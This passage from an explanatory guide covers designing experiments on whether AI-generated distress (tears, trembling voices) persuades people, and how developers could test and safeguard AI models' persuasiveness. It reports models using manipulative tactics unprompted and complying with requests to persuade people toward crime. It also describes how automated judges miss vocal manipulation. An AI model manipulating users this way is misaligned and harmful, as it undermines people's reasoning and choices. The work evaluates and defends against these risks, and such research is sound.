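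They also handled departures from the plan well. They hadn't registered their third study separately, so they labelled all its results exploratory, even though it repeated the second study's registered procedure with only one change.

Besides belief, the flood study will probably record attitudes, sharing and signatures. If the tears affected none of these four outcomes and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. The simplest remedy is to name belief as the single main outcome and call the others secondary.

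If all four matter equally, Holm's method keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 percent. Researchers sort the four p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 4, the next with 0.05 ÷ 3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. The first passes its limit of 0.0125 but the second fails its limit of 0.0167, so the researchers report one effect instead of the three with p-values below 0.05. To keep 80 percent power at the strictest limit, they would need about 42 percent more people than for a test at 0.05.

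Yes-or-no outcomes need their own calculation. If 20 percent of people sign a petition after the neutral clips, the example study could detect a rise of about 4 percentage points, averaged over both label conditions. Detecting a rise of 3 points would take roughly 2,940 people per arm. The researchers also can't measure signing beforehand, because participants haven't yet seen the petition.

### When participants guess the purpose

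Some participants may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. A weeping woman with an AI label makes the study's purpose fairly easy to guess, especially just after a question about floods.

The evidence on experimenter demand effects is mostly reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 people and found that telling participants the experimenter's intent didn't change the treatment effects. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude in their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, that the impact of demand effects is probably limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

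However, even a limited demand effect can matter when the effect under study is small. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) describes a way to measure how far demand could distort a result, by deliberately hinting at the answer the researchers want. Across 11 standard tasks, the resulting bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. That is modest for most experiments, but on the flood scale it is about 3 points, as large as the display effect the study is designed to detect.

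Demand biases the display effect only if it shifts the answers of the weeping and neutral groups by different amounts. Showing each person only one clip helps, because nobody can compare the weeping and neutral versions. The researchers can also place the first flood question among questions on other subjects. If doubts remain, they can tell a few hundred extra people in each version that the researchers expect the clip to raise belief, and tell others that the researchers expect it to lower belief. If these statements barely change the answers, demand is unlikely to explain the result.

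### When viewers leave

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they may not stay alike if a distressing clip drives people away. Suppose that tears have no effect and that each group would average 55 points if everyone stayed. Two percent of viewers close the neutral clip and 10 percent close the weeping one. Those who leave are impatient with the whole subject and would have averaged 35.

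Neutral group, remaining viewers = (55 − 0.02 × 35) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 55.4

Weeping group, remaining viewers = (55 − 0.10 × 35) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 57.2

The study would report a display effect of 1.8 points that doesn't exist. If the most sympathetic viewers had left instead, the tears would seem to lower belief.

The rating taken before the message helps here too, because the researchers have it for everyone who left. They can check whether those people started lower and adjust for it, though not for differences that the first rating doesn't capture. The other standard approach is to calculate the best and worst cases for the missing answers. With 10 percent of answers missing on a scale from 0 to 100, the true average could lie anywhere within a range of 10 points, which is too wide to establish an effect of 3 points.

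Preventing dropout after assignment works better. Everyone, including people who will be in the control groups, should read before assignment that they may see an upsetting video, so that those who object leave before then. The clip should be short, and the main question should follow directly. People who stop the clip should still be able to answer that one question for full payment.

The report should give the drop-out rate for each group. Costello and colleagues found that this rate didn't differ between people whose chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory and people whose chatbot argued against it. Their analysis included people whose chatbot hadn't followed its instructions but left out anyone who didn't finish, so they needed to check whether drop-out differed.

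### Working out the result

Suppose that the study goes as planned, with 16 messengers, and produces these averages, adjusted for the first rating:

| Group | Belief after the message |
|---|---|
| Unrelated message | 50.0 |
| Text only | 54.0 |
| Neutral, unlabelled | 55.0 |
| Distressed, unlabelled | 57.4 |
| Neutral, labelled | 54.2 |
| Distressed, labelled | 55.1 |

The next table gives the effects calculated from them. The intervals for the medium and display effects assume that these effects vary between messengers with a standard deviation of 2 points. The interval for the interaction assumes that the label changes the effect of the tears by the same amount for every messenger.

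| Effect | Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 54.0 − 50.0 | +4.0 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| Medium | 55.0 − 54.0 | +1.0 | −0.8 to 2.8 |
| Display, unlabelled | 57.4 − 55.0 | +2.4 | 0.6 to 4.2 |
| Display, labelled | 55.1 − 54.2 | +0.9 | −0.9 to 2.7 |
| Display, average | (2.4 + 0.9) ÷ 2 | +1.65 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Interaction | 0.9 − 2.4 | −1.5 | −3.6 to 0.6 |

The tears raised belief by between 0.2 and 3.1 points on average, less than the words did. The label may have removed this effect entirely or done nothing, because the interval for the interaction between the tears and the label includes zero. The tears had a significant effect without the label and no significant effect with it, but comparing those two results doesn't test whether the label changed the effect. Data Colada, a statistics blog, lists this comparison as one of the ways in which studies that are too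 small seem to find interactions.

The study also hasn't shown that labelled tears don't work. To show that, researchers use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Suppose they registered 1.5 points as the smallest effect that matters. They then run two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one to rule out effects of +1.5 or more and one to rule out effects of −1.5 or less. Both succeed only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −1.5 and +1.5. The interval for labelled tears runs from −0.6 to 2.4, so an effect large enough to matter is still possible.

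Costello and colleagues apply a stricter version to all their null results, taking whichever end of the 95 percent interval is farther from zero. In their first study, the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories moved beliefs 1.5 points more than the one that debunked them, with an interval from −0.95 to 4.01. The difference wasn't significant, but they can rule out only a difference of more than about 4 points.

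Showing that an effect is negligible takes more data than detecting one. If every messenger had the same display effect and the true effect were zero, a study would need about 1,710 people per arm for an 80 percent chance of passing the test at 1.5 points. If display effects varied across messengers with a standard deviation of 2 points, it would need about 35,000 people per arm with 16 messengers, but only about 2,250 with 64. So a researcher who hopes to show that tears add little or nothing should first generate more messengers.

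### Follow-up and debriefing

A second survey some weeks later would show whether the effect lasts. About half of the participants in the avatar study returned after two months. At that rate, each group here would shrink from 785 to about 392, and the smallest detectable interaction would grow from 3 points to 4.2. It would grow further if the first rating predicts later answers less well. A more realistic plan is to use the follow-up to estimate the average display effect, and to pay people enough to come back. Drop-out needs checking again at this stage.

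The follow-up conflicts with debriefing, in which the researchers tell participants what was false. Viewers of the unlabelled clips believe they may have watched a real woman crying. If the researchers explain at once, the later survey measures only the effect that remains after the correction. If they wait, participants hold a false belief for weeks and may repeat the story to others. Immediate debriefing should be the default, and an effect that survives it would itself be an interesting finding. An ethics committee might allow a delay for a few participants if the facts about the flood are true and only the woman is invented.

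Costello and colleagues offer a good model for the debriefing. Participants whose chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory first read that it might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. A new chatbot with access to the whole earlier conversation then rebutted each false claim, and participants rated their belief a third time. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started.

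Such an overshoot would be harmful when the flood risk is real, though it is welcome when the belief is a conspiracy theory. Someone who learns that the weeping woman never existed may decide that the flooding isn't real either. In the debriefing, the researchers should therefore tell participants plainly that they generated the woman and her tears, that the town does flood, and where to check this. This can probably work, because when Costello and colleagues also gave the correction to people whose chatbot had debunked a theory, the earlier gain in accuracy survived. The third rating shows whether the debriefing worked. Participants who signed a petition or donated also need the chance to withdraw their signature or money, since they may have acted for someone who doesn't exist.

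### Common faults

| Error | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the weeping video only with text | The report credits emotion, but nobody saw a calm version | Add the neutral clip |
| Poorly matched clips | The weeping clips are slower or look more artificial | Pretest every pair and replace the failures |
| Too few people | The interval includes both zero and effects worth having | Calculate the sample for the smallest effect that matters |
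| Overrating the earlier rating | It correlates with the later one at 0.5, not 0.8, or the effect is larger among people who never gave it | Pilot the question and plan for a smaller effect |
| One messenger, or very few | A plot shows that one face produces most of the effect | Use about 16, each in every version |
| An analysis that ignores messengers | The interval stays the same however few there are | Let the display effect vary between messengers in the model |
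| Inferring an interaction from one significant and one non-significant effect | The report gives no interval for the difference between them | Test the interaction directly |
| Excluding viewers who doubted the woman | The weeping group loses more people than the neutral one | Keep everyone, and exclude only on earlier answers |
| Picking the best of several outcomes | The headline result isn't the main outcome in the registration | Name one main outcome, or use Holm's method |
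| Demand effects | Hints about the expected answer move the ratings | One clip per person, unrelated questions, and bounds if doubts remain |
| Drop-out caused by distress | More people leave the weeping clip, or their first ratings differ | Warn everyone before assignment and ask the main question at once |
| Treating a null result as proof of no effect | The report says "no effect" and gives only a p-value | Run an equivalence test with limits set in advance |
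| A debriefing that corrects too much or too little | The third rating falls below the first, or people still believe in the woman | Separate the invented woman from the true facts, and revise after a pilot |

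## Adding faces and voices to persuasion tests of AI models

Most tests of AI models' persuasiveness use text chats. These tests now involve tens of thousands of people, but participants don't see tears or hear a voice shake. A developer could therefore have excellent evidence about how persuasive its model's arguments are without knowing how much a distressed voice would add.

### How researchers test models now

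In the usual test, participants rate a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that tries to change their minds. The model's persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Their three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults and 19 models, which argued about 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that appeal to people's values and experiences, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the bare instruction.

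Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, whether or not the claim was true. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent.

People who chatted with GPT-4o changed their minds 41 percent more than people who read a 200-word message it had written. A live agent and a recorded video may therefore differ in persuasiveness even if both show the same emotion.

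*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok the least. Instructing the models to use information made no overall difference in the first experiment, though it lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

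In this benchmark, only the human side showed a face. It was a video of 30 to 60 seconds that viewers couldn't reply to, whereas the chatbot typically wrote 614 words over seven turns. Because the human and the AI differed in medium, length and interactivity, the result doesn't show that faces are less persuasive than text.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes a fairer contest, in which humans and AI both typed. Across 18,978 conversations, AI changed attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers did. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

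The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it no longer had a lead over debaters who had practiced against it. This matters for voice tests because speech also slows an AI down.

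### OpenAI's 2024 test of a voice

OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* describes an early test of audio. More than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race either listened to a recorded clip of an AI or human voice or had a spoken conversation with the AI or a human. The researchers then measured their hypothetical party preferences. The AI clips had 78 percent of the human clips' effect, and the AI conversations had 65 percent of the human conversations' effect. A week later, the effects were 0.8 percent for AI conversations and −0.72 percent for AI clips.

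OpenAI rated the voice a low persuasion risk and the text a marginally medium one. The two tests asked about different opinions and used different human baselines, so the ratings don't show that the voice was less persuasive than the text. Nobody read the words that the voice spoke, so the voice test can't show whether hearing them was more persuasive than reading them. It also didn't compare calm and distressed versions of the same words, although OpenAI's outside testers had worried that false claims might persuade more if the model spoke "emotively or emphatically".

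At the time, persuasion was one of four risks that OpenAI tracked under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI removed it in the April 2025 revision.

### What developers and regulators track

Google still treats manipulation as a severe risk in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which lists it as a form of misuse alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes an earlier version, which refers to models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings.

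In a March post, Google DeepMind (2026) called its threshold for manipulation exploratory and said the concern was about direct interactions between people and AI. That description would cover a live agent with a trembling voice, but it might not cover a generated video of a flood victim that a campaign posts online.

The framework does allow for voice and video. When Google decides whether a new version of a model needs a full reassessment, it considers the model's modality (whether it works with text, sound or images), so a new expressive voice could be a reason to test the model again.

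Google's tests on people have used text. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using questions about public policy, money and health. Some participants chatted with the model and others read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards they could sign a petition, give up part of a bonus or take similar steps. The researchers list audio and video as future work.

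They also cite documents in which other developers discuss manipulation or related ideas, including OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec and a 2024 Anthropic study of how persuasive its models were.

In Europe, the AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. According to Akbulut and colleagues, both define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Rules about outcomes apply to a sobbing voice as much as to text, so a developer that tests only text can't know whether its voice products comply.

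### Is a text test enough?

There is a reasonable case for leaving faces and voices out, because text persuades mainly through facts and emotional appeals add little. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had AI models argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it lowered belief by only 3.8 points, even though it told many more stories and appealed more to empathy.

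Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that people changed their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. In the contest with human experts, people who said they relied on stories, shared values or listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

Human trials also cost money and delay releases, and persuasiveness may not be what limits AI's influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, a saving of roughly a quarter to a half.

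However, all the findings about emotional appeals concern words. In *Just the Facts*, the emotional material displaced facts, whereas a speaker can weep while presenting all the same facts. The finding on fear and guilt is also only a correlation. A model may turn to guilt because a participant is resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

Results for attitudes may not carry over to action either, since the facts that changed the most minds in the petition experiments led to the fewest signatures. Simon's point about attention could even be a reason to test faces, because a crying face may make somebody stop scrolling.

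The most basic problem with a text-only test is that it would give the same result whether tears added nothing or ten points. The studies of synthetic faces suggest a small effect on attitudes, but a trembling voice raised clicks on charity advertisements, which is a reason to check.

Human trials are also inexpensive by the standards of AI development. Detecting a display effect of 2 points takes about 880 people per group, before allowing for differences between messengers, so six groups would need about 5,300 people. At £12 an hour, the approximate rate in the contest with human experts, a 20-minute session costs £4 per person, or about £21,000 in all. Recruitment fees, staff time and repeating the test in several languages would add to that, but the total would still be small for a company about to release a voice to millions of people.

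### A ladder from text to tears

A persuasion test can start with text alone and add one feature at a time, such as a voice or a face. *Future You* (2025) is a partial precedent. It randomly assigned people to talk with an AI version of their older selves through text, a cloned voice or an animated avatar, and used a neutral voice as a baseline.

For a persuasion test, the ladder needs both calm and distressed versions. In this invented example, the shifts are in points out of 100, relative to people who chatted about something unrelated:

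| Condition | Shift | Compare with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 8.0 | Unrelated chat | 8.0 (words) |
| Neutral voice | 7.9 | Text | −0.1 (medium) |
| Neutral face and voice | 8.2 | Text | 0.2 (medium) |
| Distressed voice | 9.4 | Neutral voice | 1.5 (display) |
| Distressed face and voice | 10.2 | Neutral face and voice | 2.0 (display) |

If the developer had compared the distressed video only with text, it would have found a gain of 2.2 points. It might then have restricted all talking faces, even though a calm one added almost nothing. A display effect of 2.0 points would be nearly as large as the 2.3 points that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gained by telling models to use information.

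In the voice-only rows, the distressed voice adds 1.5 points. Showing distress in the face too brings the total to 2.0. If that pattern held up, restricting distressed faces but not distressed voices would achieve little.

Speech complicates the comparison with text. At 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes almost two minutes to speak, and six take nearly 12. Most voice products would give shorter answers, which contain fewer claims. When the researchers in the contest with human experts made the AI's messages shorter and slower, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Switching from text to natural spoken conversation could therefore lower persuasion, and a large loss of information could hide a real display effect.

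The text condition should therefore use the same short replies as the voice conditions. A separate group can chat with the model in text at its usual length and speed. Comparing the two text groups shows how much persuasive power the model loses by keeping its answers short enough to speak.

### Will the model display distress?

Whether an AI voice can sway people is a separate question from how often it is used to try. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish efficacy, or how much a model changes people's beliefs and behavior, from propensity, or how often it uses manipulative tactics. When they told Gemini 3 Pro to use such tactics, 30.3 percent of its replies about public policy contained at least one. When they gave it only a goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8 percent still contained at least one. Both versions were about equally persuasive on public policy, so counting tactics can't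 replace measuring their effects.

Other researchers measure only whether models attempt to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics. A later article, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports that many leading models had readily complied when simply asked to persuade others to commit a crime. It also reports that GPT and Claude models have since improved, while Gemini models have got worse.

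A test of vocal distress can use the same approach with three kinds of instruction:

- **A direct request.** "Ask for a donation, and sound close to tears."
- **Only a goal.** "Persuade this person to donate."
- **No persuasive goal.** "Answer this person's questions about the charity."

Suppose that listeners hear distress in 95 percent of conversations where the model is told to express it, 12 percent where the model is told only to seek a donation, and none in the third condition. If distress adds 2.0 points when it occurs, it adds an average of 0.12 × 2.0 = 0.24 points across the conversations in the second condition. The true figure could be higher if the model expresses distress more often to people who are more easily persuaded by it.

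A campaign can paste a model's script into another company's voice generator, so a model isn't safe just because it refuses to sound distressed. Google's framework says its evaluations should consider the systems people are likely to build with a model. For persuasion, that means testing the model's best script with both the developer's own voice and the best expressive voice anyone can buy.

### Automated judges as a first screen

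Listening to thousands of conversations takes people a long time, so developers will want software to find the ones with distressed voices. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to label manipulative tactics in transcripts, after checking it against 5,401 human annotations and some by experts. This approach fails for tone of voice, because a plea has the same transcript whether it is sobbed or spoken calmly. OpenAI's safety filter for GPT-4o had this gap in 2024 because it checked spoken output by running a moderation model over a transcript.

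The judge therefore needs the audio. Even then, it may infer the emotion from the words, as some AI judges of speech appear to do. Developers can check for this by testing whether the judge can distinguish calm from distressed readings of the same sentences.

An imperfect judge can still save a lot of work. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recorded replies sound distressed to people, and that the judge flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest:

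Correct flags = 0.80 × 50 = 40

False alarms = 0.10 × 950 = 95

People then need to listen to 135 replies instead of 1,000, but only 40 of the 135 actually sound distressed, and the judge has missed another 10. The developer should also have people check a random sample of the replies the judge didn't flag, to estimate how many distressed replies it misses.

Judges can screen for attempts to persuade, but they can't tell whether distress persuades anyone. Simulated users can't establish that either. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it had with real people, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently.

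### Human trials and reporting by channel

The human trial needs to measure a real action as well as an attitude, and to cover the settings where people will use the model. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro was most effective on financial questions and least effective on health. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A display effect measured among British donors may therefore be a poor guide to how Indian investors would react to an anxious voice.

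Participants' beliefs about the speaker matter too. In the contest with human experts, participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI. That suits research on covert campaigns, but users of a commercial assistant know they are talking to software. A developer should therefore report the display effect with and without disclosure that the speaker is an AI.

Finally, developers should publish the result for each channel instead of one overall score. These two invented models reach the same total:

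| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Neutral face and voice | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| Distressed face and voice | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Medium effect | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Display effect | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Restricting distressed voices would barely reduce model A's influence, which comes from its words, so its developer should worry more about whether its claims are accurate. If a report gave only the most persuasive version of each model, the two would look equally risky.

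### Agents that respond to the user's emotions

So far, researchers have fixed the agent's distress in advance. An agent that detects the user's emotions could choose when to sound upset, and might stop as soon as this no longer persuaded the user.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested an early form of this idea. Wearing a virtual reality headset, 24 people each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the headset secretly or openly passed their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot, which adapted its tone. The researchers left out an avatar because a visible character might have affected people's judgments.

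Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as more persuasive when it had their signals (3.75 out of 7, compared with 2.33). Across all conversations, sensing moved opinions about 0.6 points further toward the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.07. Opinions moved toward the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

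These results are striking for such a small study, but the signals may not have caused them. The chatbot received both the data and instructions to infer the person's state and choose a fitting tone when sensing was on, and neither when it was off. It also asked fewer questions with sensing on, so people may have responded to a more assertive style that had little to do with the data. Sensing made less difference to the ratings after participants learned about it, but they always learned halfway through, when they may also have been getting tired.

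A better test would keep the instructions the same and change only the data. Some participants' agents would get their real signals, while others would get signals recorded from somebody else:

Effect of sensing = shift with the person's own signals − shift with another person's signals

If the two shifts were equal, the agent would gain nothing from reading the user, however attentive it seemed.

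The ladder also needs to change, because researchers can't hold the display constant if the agent decides when to sound distressed. They can instead randomize whether the agent is allowed to decide. One group would talk with an agent that must stay calm, another with an agent that sounds distressed at fixed points, and a third with an agent that chooses its moments based on the user's signals. The difference between the last two groups would show how much good timing adds. Some commercial voice models already detect emotion in the user's speech, so the agent doesn't need a headset to pick up these signals.

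### What result should trigger a safeguard

Google's framework sets alert thresholds below the level of capability that it considers dangerous. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to that level and plans a response. Similar thresholds would suit displays of distress, with separate ones for what the model does and for how well it persuades people.

If a model sounds distressed to get something from a user, and nobody asked it to sound that way, the developer should fix that without waiting for a human trial. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation, even when it fails, harms people by undermining their ability to reason. A model whose voice trembles while it reads a sad story aloud is different, because it isn't trying to get anything from the listener.

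Restricting displays of distress that users request requires evidence that the displays persuade people, since novelists and game designers have good reasons to ask for them. Suppose a developer decides in advance that an effect of 1.5 points is large enough to matter, and the trial finds an effect of 2.0 points with a 95 percent interval from 0.6 to 3.4. The display probably persuades people, but its true effect could still be below 1.5 points.

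A sensible rule is to act when the interval excludes zero and the estimate is above the limit, starting with measures that are easy to reverse. The developer shouldn't wait for certainty, because even if the true effect is 2.0, it would need about 6,900 people per group for an even chance that the whole interval lies above 1.5. The developer could block distressed voices in fundraising, sales and political conversations while still allowing them in fiction. It could also warn users when the agent makes its request. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite research in which such a warning made people less likely to comply with a manipulative chatbot.

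The trigger shouldn't depend on whether the AI outperforms a human, although OpenAI's 2024 comparison might suggest that it should, because a synthetic voice with 65 percent of a person's effect can hold thousands of conversations at once. Simon's point about the cost of reaching people weakens this argument for political campaigns, which have to find their audience, but it matters little for a companion app, whose users open it every day.

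Google also considers what other public models can already do when it decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable. Since anyone can buy a voice that cries on command, one developer's restrictions may do little to stop a determined fundraiser. But the developer can remove unprompted distress, which users encounter without anyone having chosen it. The developer should run the ladder again with any safeguard switched on, and conclude that the safeguard hasn't worked if the display effect is still around 2 points.
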